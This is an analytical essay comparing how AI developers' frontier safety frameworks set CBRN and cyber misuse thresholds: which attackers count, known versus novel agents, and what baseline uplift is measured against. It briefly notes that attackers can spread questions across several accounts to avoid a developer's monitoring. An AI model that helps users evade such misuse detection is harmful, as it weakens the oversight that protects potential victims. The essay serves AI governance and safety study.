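Each new member might refuse, quit, talk to a friend or go to the police. Suppose each person in a plot has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. One person then stays hidden 90 percent of the time and a team of five 59 percent. Multiplying these figures by the chances of having all four skills without a model gives about 0.14 percent for the individual and 12 percent for the team. The team's advantage shrinks but is still large. With these numbers the best size is ten people, because beyond that the added risk of exposure from each recruit outweighs the added chance of having all four skills.

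If a model supplied two of the four skills, the best size would fall to seven. A model can therefore change how many people an attacker needs as well as what the attacker can do. Replacing an accomplice with a model removes one person who could reveal the plan, although a developer that monitors its product may notice the conversations. A team can make detection harder by spreading its questions over several accounts so that none looks suspicious. That is a good reason for Anthropic's safeguards to mention small teams, but one person with several accounts could do the same.

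These figures apply to a team that already exists. If only one graduate in a million is willing to attack, a would-be leader is very unlikely to find four more among her acquaintances, and asking around could expose her. An extremist organization has already brought willing people together and may lack only the skills. Groups are therefore probably much rarer than willing individuals but more dangerous when they form, and a threshold that covers both has to account for these differences.

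### Team size in threat assessments

Zhang gives the headcounts that the frameworks omit. The taxonomy has five tiers of organizational capacity, which differ in both size and structure.

| Tier | People | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Siloed | One, or a cluster of two to four | The same people perform every function |
| Group | About 4 to 12 | Informal leadership |
| Specialized | 12 to 30 | Defined roles |
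| Structured | 30 to 100 | Central command |
| Institutional | 100 or more | Knowledge that does not depend on particular members |

Zhang bases the middle tiers on a typology that Kilberg (2012) applied to 254 cases from a database of terrorism between 1970 and 2007. To show why structure matters, Zhang cites Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), who linked the size and connectedness of terrorist organizations to how lethal they were. This evidence is useful, but it does not show that a larger group is better at a difficult laboratory project. It concerns terrorism in general, and a large organization can kill more people with guns and ordinary bombs by carrying out more attacks.

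The lowest tier is also too broad for the question that Anthropic's wording raises. It includes both a lone person and a cluster of four, who in the example above would be about 76 times as likely to have all the necessary skills between them. Zhang groups them because neither has any real division of labor, but four people can fill gaps in each other's knowledge without formal roles.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report from Shanghai AI Lab, also doesn't clearly separate individuals from small teams. One of its categories consists of "solo actors" with postdoctoral expertise, but its examples include "small teams".

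Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) distinguish lone actors from organized groups more clearly in their research review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. They argue that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and that limited expertise and practical ability still hold them back. Organized groups can turn the same information into "operational capacity" because they pool skills and infrastructure. This agrees with the example, in which a team was more likely to have whatever the model left out. But it is a judgment about how groups work, and they cite no experiment comparing groups with individuals. They recommend that evaluations report uplift separately for different kinds of users.

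A few historical cases are relevant but do not settle the matter. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, was an organized group. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes investigations that attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and infected 17 others, to a single perpetrator. This person knew how to produce highly purified spores and had access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. The case shows that one person with such expertise and equipment can be enough, but it leaves open whether someone with a basic technical background could do the same.

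### Whether uplift studies have compared teams with individuals

Researchers have tested both teams and individuals, but no published uplift study appears to have compared the two on the same task. In the study reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gave pairs of people six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. In some pairs, neither member had formal training, while in others both had some training and practical experience. Control pairs had only the internet, while the rest could also use Llama 3 with search and programming tools. Meta found no significant uplift. Because nobody worked alone, the study cannot show whether a second person made the model more or less useful. Meta also did not test a beginner working with someone more experienced.

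RAND used three-person teams in an earlier exercise. Anthropic's weapons scenarios for Mythos 5 did too, again with no individuals for comparison.

Other studies have measured people one at a time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 biology novices on computer-based tasks, 47 of whom had science or technical backgrounds. In the largest laboratory trial of novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. This suggests that studies of individuals might miss how much one experienced member can help a group by demonstrating a technique and correcting the others as they try it.

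Studies of teams need more participants, which probably explains much of the gap. A team produces one result however many people are in it. With 100 volunteers, researchers could compare 50 individuals who have a model with 50 who do not, but only ten teams of five who have it with ten who do not. A study that varied both team size and access to the model would need four sets of participants. Comparing each team with the same number of people working separately would also help distinguish the effect of cooperation from the effect of numbers.

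Developers could roughly estimate how teams would perform from the individual results they already have. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by Reflection, an AI developer, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups, and Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices. Of all the possible five-person teams of Kimi users, 78 percent would have included at least one of the two people who scored above zero. For Beam, 50 percent would have included the one person who did. Those teams would have done better than the typical individual only if the other members had recognized the better plan and followed it, and a score above zero is still far from a workable weapon.

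## Matching actors to known and novel weapons

Reflection's novices planned to reconstruct a virus that already exists. Companies usually write their thresholds the same way, pairing novices with known agents and experts with novel ones. This leaves out experts who want a known agent and novices who want a novel one.

The table shows which threshold covers each pair of actor and weapon type. It counts the state programs and expert-backed teams in Anthropic's framework as experts. "Literally" marks pairs that fit a threshold's wording, though the company may not have had them in mind.

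| Version | Novice, known agent | Novice, novel agent | Expert, known agent | Expert, novel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Beta (December 2023) | High; Critical if "anyone" could do it | High, literally | Medium | High; Critical if highly dangerous |
| Google 1.0 (May 2024) | Amateur level | None | None | Expert level |
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Its only CBRN threshold | The same, literally | None | None |
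| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Lower | Lower, literally | Upper, for state programs | Upper, for state programs |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | High | None | None | Critical, if highly dangerous |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.2 (February to April 2026) | Lower | Upper, literally | None | Upper |
| Anthropic 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | Lower | None | None | Upper |

Google's later versions are missing because Google no longer distinguishes known agents from novel ones.

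The usual pairing has become stricter over time. In 2023, OpenAI's High level covered models that enabled people with basic training to create "a CBRN threat", which could be known or novel. OpenAI added the word "known" in 2025. Anthropic did not restrict its lower threshold to existing weapons until February 2026, and the restriction appears only in the title, "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". The definition itself covers any chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

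The lack of a threshold for novices making novel agents matters little for deciding when a model becomes dangerous. A model that could guide a science graduate all the way to a novel agent could almost certainly do the same for an expert, so it would already have crossed the upper threshold. Anthropic follows this order in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. It concentrates on moderately well-resourced programs and plans to consider small groups and individuals once AI makes novel weapons a plausible threat.

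At the other extreme, a model will probably be able to help experts with known agents before it can help anyone else, so leaving out this pair could remove the earliest warning.

### What happened to experts with known agents

OpenAI covered this pair at its Medium level until April 2025. It said it dropped that level because its lower levels had no operational role, but this does not explain why it did not move the expert clause elsewhere.

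The reason is fair for releases, which a Medium rating did not block. But the company also planned to record each model's level on a regularly updated scorecard. A move from Low to Medium would have shown readers that a model had begun to help experts with known weapons, and the current framework has no equivalent signal.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had added a threshold covering the same pair. A model that greatly sped up a government's production of a known agent could have crossed the state-program threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that threshold with one titled "Novel chemical/biological weapons production". Since then, neither company has had a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards when a model helps experts make known agents.

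The lowest CBRN tier in OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators includes help to experts. Its examples for that tier are surprisingly strong. They include troubleshooting common failures without being asked and giving "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters". An expert could make good use of both. The document defines systemic risk to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, and an expert with a known agent might well cause that many.

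### Whether experts need little help

OpenAI's 2023 view that experts working with known agents posed limited risk depends partly on the assumption that they can already make these agents without much help. An Anthropic trial casts doubt on this assumption. PhD-level experts wrote step-by-step protocols for reconstructing a virus chosen to be difficult. According to Anthropic, their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, and the company treats an average of 1.8 or more as grounds for ruling out the dangerous capability. Although the virus was deliberately difficult and a written protocol is only a partial test, the result suggests that people with doctorates may have plenty of room for improvement even with a known agent.

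Anthropic listed this trial among its tests for novel weapons, although reconstructing a virus means making one that already exists. This makes sense for ruling out danger, because experts who cannot reconstruct a difficult virus are unlikely to design a worse one. A nearly flawless protocol would have been harder to interpret, because it would have been strong evidence about experts making known agents, and Anthropic had no threshold for that combination.

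Assessments of the lower threshold also include evidence about experts. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of how Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model probably crossed that threshold and could save "even experts" substantial time. Saving experts time is some evidence of the model's capability, but it does not directly show that a novice could succeed.

State programs are another reason for doubt. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic thinks access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could accelerate these programs. They presumably already employ experts, so a model would help them work faster, produce more or fail less often. A threshold based only on whether a model "enables" someone would miss all of these kinds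 of help.

How much the omission matters depends on how deadly known agents are. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 experts make one attempt a century between them. Suppose a model raises their chance of success with a known agent by 20 percentage points.

added deaths per year = attempts per year × uplift × deaths per successful attack

known agent that kills 1,000: 0.01 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 2

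known agent that kills 1 million: 0.01 × 0.20 × 1,000,000 = 2,000

In the earlier example, novices with known agents and experts with novel ones each added 200 deaths a year. The omitted pair, experts with known agents, is a minor concern if known agents kill about 1,000 people. If a known agent can kill a million, this pair adds ten times as many deaths as experts with novel agents. Novices with known agents would then add about 200,000 deaths a year, but only once a model was good enough to help them. Until then, experts with known agents could account for most of the added risk.

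The omission is therefore hardest to justify for a model that is approaching the novice threshold but does not yet have the associated safeguards.

The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* addresses a different gap, the one between Anthropic's two thresholds. It proposes keeping both as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. A similar warning level below the novice threshold could cover experts working with known agents without requiring a company to withhold every model that helps a scientist.

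### When "novel" means "worse"

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat novel agents as more dangerous than known ones, but they use existing diseases to describe how dangerous a novel agent could be.

Anthropic refers to COVID-19 for both known and novel weapons. For known weapons, it cites the pandemic's cost of trillions of dollars to indicate the damage a biological attack could do, along with estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 2 percent of the world's population and the Black Death killed 30 percent of Europe's. Its upper threshold covers only novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, so a known pathogen that could do as much damage would not count.

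OpenAI's Critical level has the same problem. Its example is an agent comparable to "a novel CDC Class A biological agent", but the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) puts in its top class already exist. A model that enabled an expert to make one of them would not meet the Critical threshold's expert clause, but a model that enabled the same expert to make a new, equally deadly agent would.

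There is a good argument for treating known and novel agents differently. OpenAI expects society to have few safeguards against a novel agent, whereas doctors may already have tests, treatments or vaccines for a known one. But this argument depends on what defenses exist, and novelty is only a rough guide to that. Some known agents have no good vaccine, and an existing treatment might work against a slightly modified agent.

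Anthropic argues that damage may be higher if someone engineers a novel weapon to be worse than anything seen before. But a new design may not work as intended, whereas a pathogen that has already caused a pandemic is known to be able to spread. Anthropic acknowledges that it is much less certain about every aspect of novel weapons, so they could be less dangerous than it fears as well as more.

Requiring both novelty and severity also excludes weak novel agents, which OpenAI's High level used to cover. Anthropic's severity requirement probably excludes most new chemical weapons too, even though the threshold's title includes chemical weapons. The company thinks catastrophic harm from chemical weapons would require many smaller attacks, which would give authorities chances to detect them.

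### Grading by harm

Google DeepMind (2025) avoided the problem in version 2.0 of its framework by dropping "known" and "novel" and referring to a mass casualty event, whatever the agent. The company says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, and Meta also grades outcomes by impact.

The advantage of Google's current wording is clearest for experts, because it covers those working with known agents if their resources are low or medium. Suppose one scientist with little money wants to recreate a pathogen that once caused a pandemic, and another wants to make a new chemical that might kill 40 people. A model that enabled only one of them would not cross OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds, because the first scientist's agent is known and the second's would do too little harm. Under Google's wording, the first case could count toward the Critical Capability Level, while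 the second could count at most toward the lower tracked level.

Grading by harm has its own drawbacks. The boundary between Google's two levels is as unclear as the boundary between known and novel agents. Testers also have to estimate the harm. For a known agent, they can use past outbreaks and attacks, but for a novel agent they have to rely mostly on judgment. If Google's unpublished reference scenarios mostly involve known agents because their harm is easier to estimate, the distinction between known and novel will still affect assessments, even though the threshold doesn't mention it.

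Google also loses the early warning that OpenAI once wanted from weak novel agents. A model that helped an expert invent a weak new agent would add little expected harm, but it might show that the next model could help invent a dangerous agent.

### What counts as novel

None of the three companies defines "novel" in its thresholds. Google DeepMind came closest in 2024, when it explained its concern about experts. It said a very small number of biological agents could cause exceptional harm, and it worried about "enhancements to these agents" or the discovery of other, equally harmful agents. That covers both modified and new agents, but only the most dangerous ones.

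"Novel" could describe an agent's design, a change to an existing agent, or the method of making or delivering an agent. The table shows how the companies' wordings seem to treat each case, leaving severity aside.

| Case | OpenAI, "novel threat vector" | Anthropic 3.4, "novel development" of weapons | Google 1.0, "novel biothreats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design unlike any existing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
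| Known agent modified to do more harm | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Known agent made by a new route | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| Known agent delivered in a new way | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| Natural pathogen nobody has used as a weapon | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |

OpenAI's phrase "threat vector" is broader than "agent" and could include a new method of delivery. In its document for regulators, OpenAI lists discovering "novel agents, pathways" as an example for the top tier. A pathway could be a way of producing an agent or a whole plan of attack.

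Anthropic's current definition refers to "novel development of chemical and biological weapons". Because "novel" describes the development, a new way of making an old weapon might qualify. However, the definition also refers to agent design, which suggests that Anthropic mainly has new agents in mind. Modified agents more clearly count as novel, because in its February report Anthropic moved known weapons engineered to be more damaging into the section on novel weapons.

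Natural pathogens are hard to classify because a pathogen can be well known without ever having been developed as a weapon. *CB Threat Models* describes known weapons as "previously developed" ones. On that reading, a well-known disease would count as a novel weapon the first time anyone tried to use it in an attack. A novice who made it would then fall outside Anthropic's lower threshold, which is very unlikely to be what Anthropic intended.

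In 2025, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave an example that is just as hard to classify. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Claude Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models in tests. Kaplan said someone could try to synthesize "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". The more dangerous flu could be a known historical strain or a novel, modified one. The distinction made no difference at the time, because Anthropic's lower threshold covered both. Under the current titles, only the historical strain clearly belongs under the lower threshold.

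The classification can also change while the agent stays the same. If a research group publishes a modified agent, the next person to make it is copying a documented design. A model that helps that person would then fall under the novice threshold, even if the agent is as deadly as anything the upper threshold covers.

The missing definition of "novel" may matter most for new production routes. Suppose an expert uses a model to find a much simpler way to make a known agent and then shares it. Novices who could not have made the agent before might now be able to make it without a model. If "novel" refers only to the agent, the model has helped an expert make a known one, which crosses neither OpenAI's threshold nor Anthropic's.

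## The tools the actor is assumed to have already

Uplift is the difference between what an actor can do with a model and without it, so measuring it requires a fixed baseline. If an expert published a simpler way to make a known agent, novices could do more without a model. Any given model would then provide them with less uplift, even though the world would be more dangerous.

For the same reason, good instructions are not enough to show uplift. In Amazon's study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, graders sometimes rated model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift over public tools only for radiological weapons.

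### One model, three answers

Take an invented novice who has a 12 percent chance of making a known agent with a new model. Without it, the chance would be 2 percent with the tools of 2021, 6 percent with a model from 2023, and 9 percent with the other models that are public today. The subtraction used so far gives uplift as a difference, but it can also be a ratio:

uplift as a ratio = (chance with the new model) ÷ (chance with the baseline)

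| Baseline | Chance with the baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 10 points | 6 times |
| A 2023 model | 6% | 6 points | 2 times |
| Today's other public models | 9% | 3 points | 1.3 times |

The expected toll is the same in every row. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, as in the earlier example about novices, it is 10 × 0.12 × 1,000 = 1,200 deaths a year. The baseline determines how many of those deaths are attributed to the new model, which is 1,000 if the baseline is the tools of 2021 and 300 if it is today's other models.

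The difference between the chances of success with and without the model is usually a better guide to added harm than the ratio, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the difference. The ratio can be large even when little has changed. If a model raised the chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000, the uplift would be tenfold, but almost everyone would still fail. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio can't be calculated. Ratios are still useful when nobody knows how many people attempt attacks but there is some record of how often successful attacks happen, since a sixfold uplift would then mean roughly six times as many successful attacks.

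Like Anthropic's "significantly help", OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance fits either measure. Google's "additional expected harm" is a difference.

### What the three developers assume

| Document and threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, announcement of version 1.0 (September 2023) | "non-AI baselines (e.g. search engines or textbooks)" |
| OpenAI 2, High (April 2025) | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
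| OpenAI 2, Critical (April 2025) | None |
| Google 3.1, both CBRN levels (April 2026) | "a baseline without generative AI" |
| Anthropic 3.4, lower threshold (July 2026) | None |
| Anthropic 3.4, upper threshold (July 2026) | "access only to the best AI models as of 2023" |

Anthropic began with two comparisons that can conflict. When it announced its first policy, it measured misuse against a baseline of search engines and textbooks. The policy itself defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". If an attacker could have got the same help from a rival's chatbot, the devastation would have occurred without Anthropic's model, even though the model gave much more help than a textbook would have.

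OpenAI's baseline limits the actor to the tools available in 2021, including laboratory equipment and instructional videos. Google's baseline removes generative AI but appears to leave the rest of today's tools in place. If better equipment and videos alone had raised a novice's chance of success from 2 to 4 percent since 2021, and a novice with the model had a 12 percent chance, uplift would be 8 percentage points against Google's baseline and 10 against OpenAI's. Two of OpenAI's 10 points would come from better equipment and videos rather than AI, unless testers also limited the novice with the model to the tools of 2021.

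The word "unlimited" in OpenAI's baseline could cover subscriptions to scientific journals and specialist databases that a real novice in 2021 might not have had. If testers include them, the baseline rises and a model has to do more to cross the threshold.

In its document for regulators, OpenAI uses different baselines for neighboring tiers. A model belongs in the lowest CBRN tier if it offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no year specified, and in the middle tier if it enables novices relative to the tools of 2021. Since 2021, some search engines have begun showing AI-written answers above their results. A model might therefore offer little beyond a 2026 search engine but still give a novice decisive help by 2021 standards, and so fit both tiers. A cautious reading would place it in the higher tier, though OpenAI gives no rule for this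 case.

Anthropic's upper threshold assumes the well-resourced team already has an AI model from 2023, so help that such a model could provide doesn't count. This probably makes little difference, because 2023 models were far from replacing a world-leading specialist. It matters more that the threshold excludes models released since then. Otherwise a developer could argue that its model doesn't replace a specialist because a rival's model has already done so. However, Anthropic introduces the year with "e.g.", so it is an example rather than a fixed rule.

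For the lower threshold, Anthropic does not specify what a model's help should be compared with, so a developer applying it to the model in the example could report an uplift of either 10 points or 3. The recommended safety argument, that small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, does not specify a comparison either. If the comparison is with people who have only rivals' models, the argument becomes easier to make every time a rival releases a stronger model.

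### How small steps add up

The moving-baseline problem arises when a company compares each model with the latest ones instead of with a fixed point. For example, a company might compare each model with its predecessor and act only if the novice's chance of success at least doubles. If the chance starts at 2 percent and each of ten releases multiplies it by 1.2, it reaches about 12 percent without any release triggering action.

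| Release | Chance of success | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 4.1% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 7 | 7.2% | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 12.4% | 1.2 times | 6.2 times |

The company never acts, even though novices end up about six times as likely to succeed. With a fixed baseline, it would have acted at the fourth release.

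The problem is worse when several companies are involved. In the first example, the chance of success rises from 2 percent to 6, then 9, then 12. If three companies released the three models in turn, each could accurately report a modest increase of 3 or 4 percentage points, and nobody would have to answer for the total of 10.

The two comparisons can give different impressions of the same model, as they do for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes relative to earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. Yet EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rates the model High in biology and chemistry, a threshold that OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021. A reader who saw only the comparison with earlier models might conclude that the model posed little risk.

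A model can also add risk without adding capability. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's system-level filters switched off, and the variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Earlier models tested in the same way had refused more, a difference that comparing the models' capabilities would not have revealed. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

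Once models have passed a threshold measured against a fixed baseline, such as 2021, nearly every later model will pass it too, and developers can no longer use the threshold to distinguish a slightly stronger model from a much more dangerous one. They therefore also need to compare new models with earlier ones to see how fast the danger is growing.

OpenAI may change its baseline when it rewrites its framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), outside organizations will take part in the revision. Replacing the tools of 2021 with a model from 2023 would cut the uplift in the first example from 10 points to 6 without making the model being tested any safer. If OpenAI moves the baseline date, it could avoid confusion by reporting results against both baselines for a while.

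### When an equal model is already public

Measuring against 2021 can also lead a company to restrict a model that adds almost nothing. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, blocking biology questions on a new one will inconvenience students and researchers but barely hinder an attacker. On this view, only uplift over what is already public should affect a release.

The argument is sound when the other model is as capable and attackers can use it. Models with published weights come closest to meeting these conditions, because developers cannot recall the weights. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it.

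Even two equally capable and protected models can be riskier than one. If an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of defeating each model's safeguards, adding a second model raises the chance of defeating at least one model's safeguards from 10 percent to 19 percent (1 − 0.9²).

The argument becomes circular when rivals use it about each other. Two companies with equally capable models could each relax their safeguards because the other's model is available, which would worsen the baseline they were both relying on. Anthropic describes a similar collective action problem to explain why it no longer promises to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its rivals do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

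All three developers leave room for the argument, with different conditions.

| Company | What other companies' models can affect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The level of safeguards it requires | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, public acknowledgment, and stronger safeguards than the other developer's |
| Google | Whether it accepts the remaining risk of a release, and how much security it recommends | Review by the usual governance body |
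| Anthropic | Whether it goes ahead when industry-wide risk is high | Extra analysis in a Risk Report, and approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role |

Google separates the two comparisons. It first decides whether a model has reached a capability level, using the baseline without generative AI. It then considers other public models when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also lower the recommended security against theft if public models with weaker security have much the same capabilities. A Google model could therefore reach the Critical Capability Level and be released with lighter protection because a rival's similar model is poorly protected. Google does not promise to stay stricter than that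 rival or to announce that it has relied on the comparison.

OpenAI promises both, but the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully also has the moving-baseline problem, because several adjustments could each pass but together raise risk substantially. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The promise of public acknowledgment doesn't cover that routine judgment, so rivals' models could influence a decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

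Anthropic has the best answer to the moving-baseline problem. It says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. When it relies on the comparison with other companies' models and industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules show the total risk as well as the risk the model adds. But the duty to explain depends on Anthropic's own judgment of whether industry-wide risk is high and whether the comparison played a "major" role.

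### Testing people who have used AI for years

OpenAI's and Google's baselines require an estimate of what people could do without current AI, and fewer people each year have learned to work that way. Researchers can withhold a model from a control group, as the Amazon team did by providing an ordinary search engine instead, but they cannot remove what the participants have already learned from chatbots. A student who has spent three years asking a model to explain laboratory methods may do better without it than a student could have done in 2021, while one who has always relied on a model to find and summarize sources may do worse.

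These effects could distort the results considerably. If past use of AI has raised the control group's chance of success from 2 to 4 percent, the measured uplift of the model in the first example falls from 10 percentage points to 8, and the ratio falls from six to three. If reliance on AI has instead lowered the control group's chance to 1 percent, the uplift becomes 11 points and the ratio twelve. The ratio changes much more because the control group's chance of success is its denominator.

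Researchers could reuse results from control groups tested before chatbots were common, but only if the new participants had similar backgrounds and did the same task, graded the same way. They could also ask experts to estimate how a novice would have done in 2021, but that would replace a measurement with an opinion. OpenAI's four tests of GPT-6 Astra for the High threshold compared the model with experts instead. Because the tests included neither novices nor the tools of 2021, they could not measure uplift over OpenAI's stated baseline.

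Anthropic's 2023 baseline is easier to reproduce in one respect, because a control group could use a model from that year if its developer still runs it or has published its weights. Participants in 2026 would probably use it more effectively than people did in 2023, because they have had years of practice with chatbots. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the old and new models the same questions with no human user, but this would measure the models' answers rather than what people can do with them.

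A fixed baseline is still useful for judging total risk. But as time passes, a company that says its model provides little uplift over the tools available in 2021 will rely more on inference and less on direct measurement.

### Whether each actor needs its own baseline

A state weapons program in 2021 already had tools that a novice lacks today, such as secure laboratories, specialist staff and classified research. Suppose such a program would have a 20 percent chance of success using only public information, 60 percent using its own resources, and 65 percent using those resources and a new model. The model's uplift would be 5 percentage points, but testers who used a novice's baseline of public information would report 45.

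A similar problem arises within Google's "low to medium resourced" range, because only the richer actors can hire experts instead of using a model. Google's baseline excludes generative AI but leaves open whether the actor can pay for human help. The exclusion may be too broad for specialists, because some protein design programs are themselves generative AI. A baseline without software that a scientist already uses would exaggerate how much a new chatbot adds.

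OpenAI already uses different baseline dates for different users. It measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, but its threshold for models that speed up AI research uses its own researchers' 2024 baseline. It gives no date for the expert developing a novel threat.

Separate baselines would be more accurate but would give companies more room to choose convenient ones. Outsiders cannot check what a secret weapons program has, and a developer could make almost any uplift look small by assuming that the program already runs excellent AI models. One compromise would be to use the same AI cutoff for every actor but specify each actor's staff, equipment and other software separately. Anthropic comes close to this in its upper threshold, which combines an AI cutoff with an example of the team's staff and budget. The compromise works less well for a state that has built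 its own AI models since the cutoff, because help the state could already get from those models would be counted as uplift from a new one.

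## Thresholds that name no actor

Companies that set a threshold without naming an actor don't have to choose a separate baseline for each kind of attacker. They define such thresholds either by a task the model completes, such as breaking into a well-protected system, or by how much harm would follow from the model's help, whoever received it.

| Threshold | Type | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
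| OpenAI, cyber High | Task | Removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Task | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devising and executing new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| Google, cyber | Harm | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
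| Google, harmful manipulation | Both | Substantially changing people's beliefs and behavior, with added expected harm at severe scale |
| Google, research automation | Task | Doing all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic, automated research | Both | Costs within a factor of five of human staff, and a comparison with the earlier pace of progress |

xAI goes further and states some of its thresholds as benchmark scores.

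### What takes the actor's place

OpenAI distinguishes its cyber thresholds largely by the target, whereas it distinguishes its biology thresholds largely by the actor. From High to Critical, the biology threshold moves from a novice to an expert, while the cyber threshold moves from "reasonably hardened" targets to "hardened" ones, meaning targets with strong protections. OpenAI defines neither cyber term, so readers have to interpret a vague description of the target instead of the actor.

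The Critical threshold still implies a user. Its second half concerns a model that can attack "given only a high level desired goal", which someone has to supply. That person needs no skill, and so could be the "anyone" that OpenAI removed from its biology thresholds. The description of the risk also refers to catastrophe from "unilateral actors", presumably people who need nobody else's cooperation.

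OpenAI doesn't specify whose bottlenecks a model must remove to cross the High threshold, which makes the threshold harder to interpret. A shortage of skilled hackers holds back a small criminal group much more than a state agency that employs thousands of them. If a model removed this bottleneck only for the small group, it would be unclear from OpenAI's wording whether the model had crossed the threshold.

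Thresholds for automated AI research have less need to name a threat actor because the developer is the main user. OpenAI's High level is a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google and Anthropic also compare models with staff like their own, but their standards differ. A model that did the research at three times the cost of human staff would be within Anthropic's cost limit but probably not Google's.

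Google says these thresholds are easier to assess than misuse thresholds. Misuse tests have to be conservative because outsiders who want to misuse a model may work much harder than Google's testers to draw out its abilities. Google does not expect anyone to put much more effort than it does into AI research, so it can use its own record of progress as evidence. It does consider threat actors when it discusses theft, warning that anyone with enough computing power who obtained a fully automated researcher could soon build far more powerful models.

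### How Google dropped the amateur

Google's first framework, published in May 2024, had two cyber levels. One covered models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. The other covered models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with weak security, and it named no attacker.

In February 2025, Google replaced the amateur in its threshold with a measure of cost. A model now met the threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. Google did not specify whose costs must fall, but the threshold still implies a change in who can attack. On budget alone, a tenfold cut would bring a $10 million operation, RAND's limit for OC4, within the $1 million limit for OC3.

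Google removed the cost measure in September 2025. The April 2026 version has a single cyber level, which refers only to uplift and expected harm. As with the CBRN levels, Google explained these revisions only in general terms, and it does not seem to have said why it stopped mentioning the amateur.

Under the 2024 wording, a model that made professional criminals far more productive but did not help amateurs would not have crossed the amateur level. It could cross the current level if the added harm were severe.

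Google still considers particular attackers when it recommends security levels. It says that "well-resourced state actors" might be interested in a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. But it recommends the same security level as for CBRN, level 2+, which is aimed at insiders and non-state attackers. Google accepts this mismatch because it expects automated defenses and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, and because stronger security would slow innovation.

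### Who counts toward expected harm

A harm threshold names no actor, but to estimate how much harm a model adds, a tester has to decide who would attack, how often, and how much the model would help them. The numbers below are invented.

| Attackers | Attempts a year | Uplift | Damage per successful attack | Added damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 50,000 | 2 points | $100,000 | $100 million |
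| Criminal groups | 500 | 10 points | $20 million | $1 billion |
| State units | 10 | 5 points | $4 billion | $2 billion |

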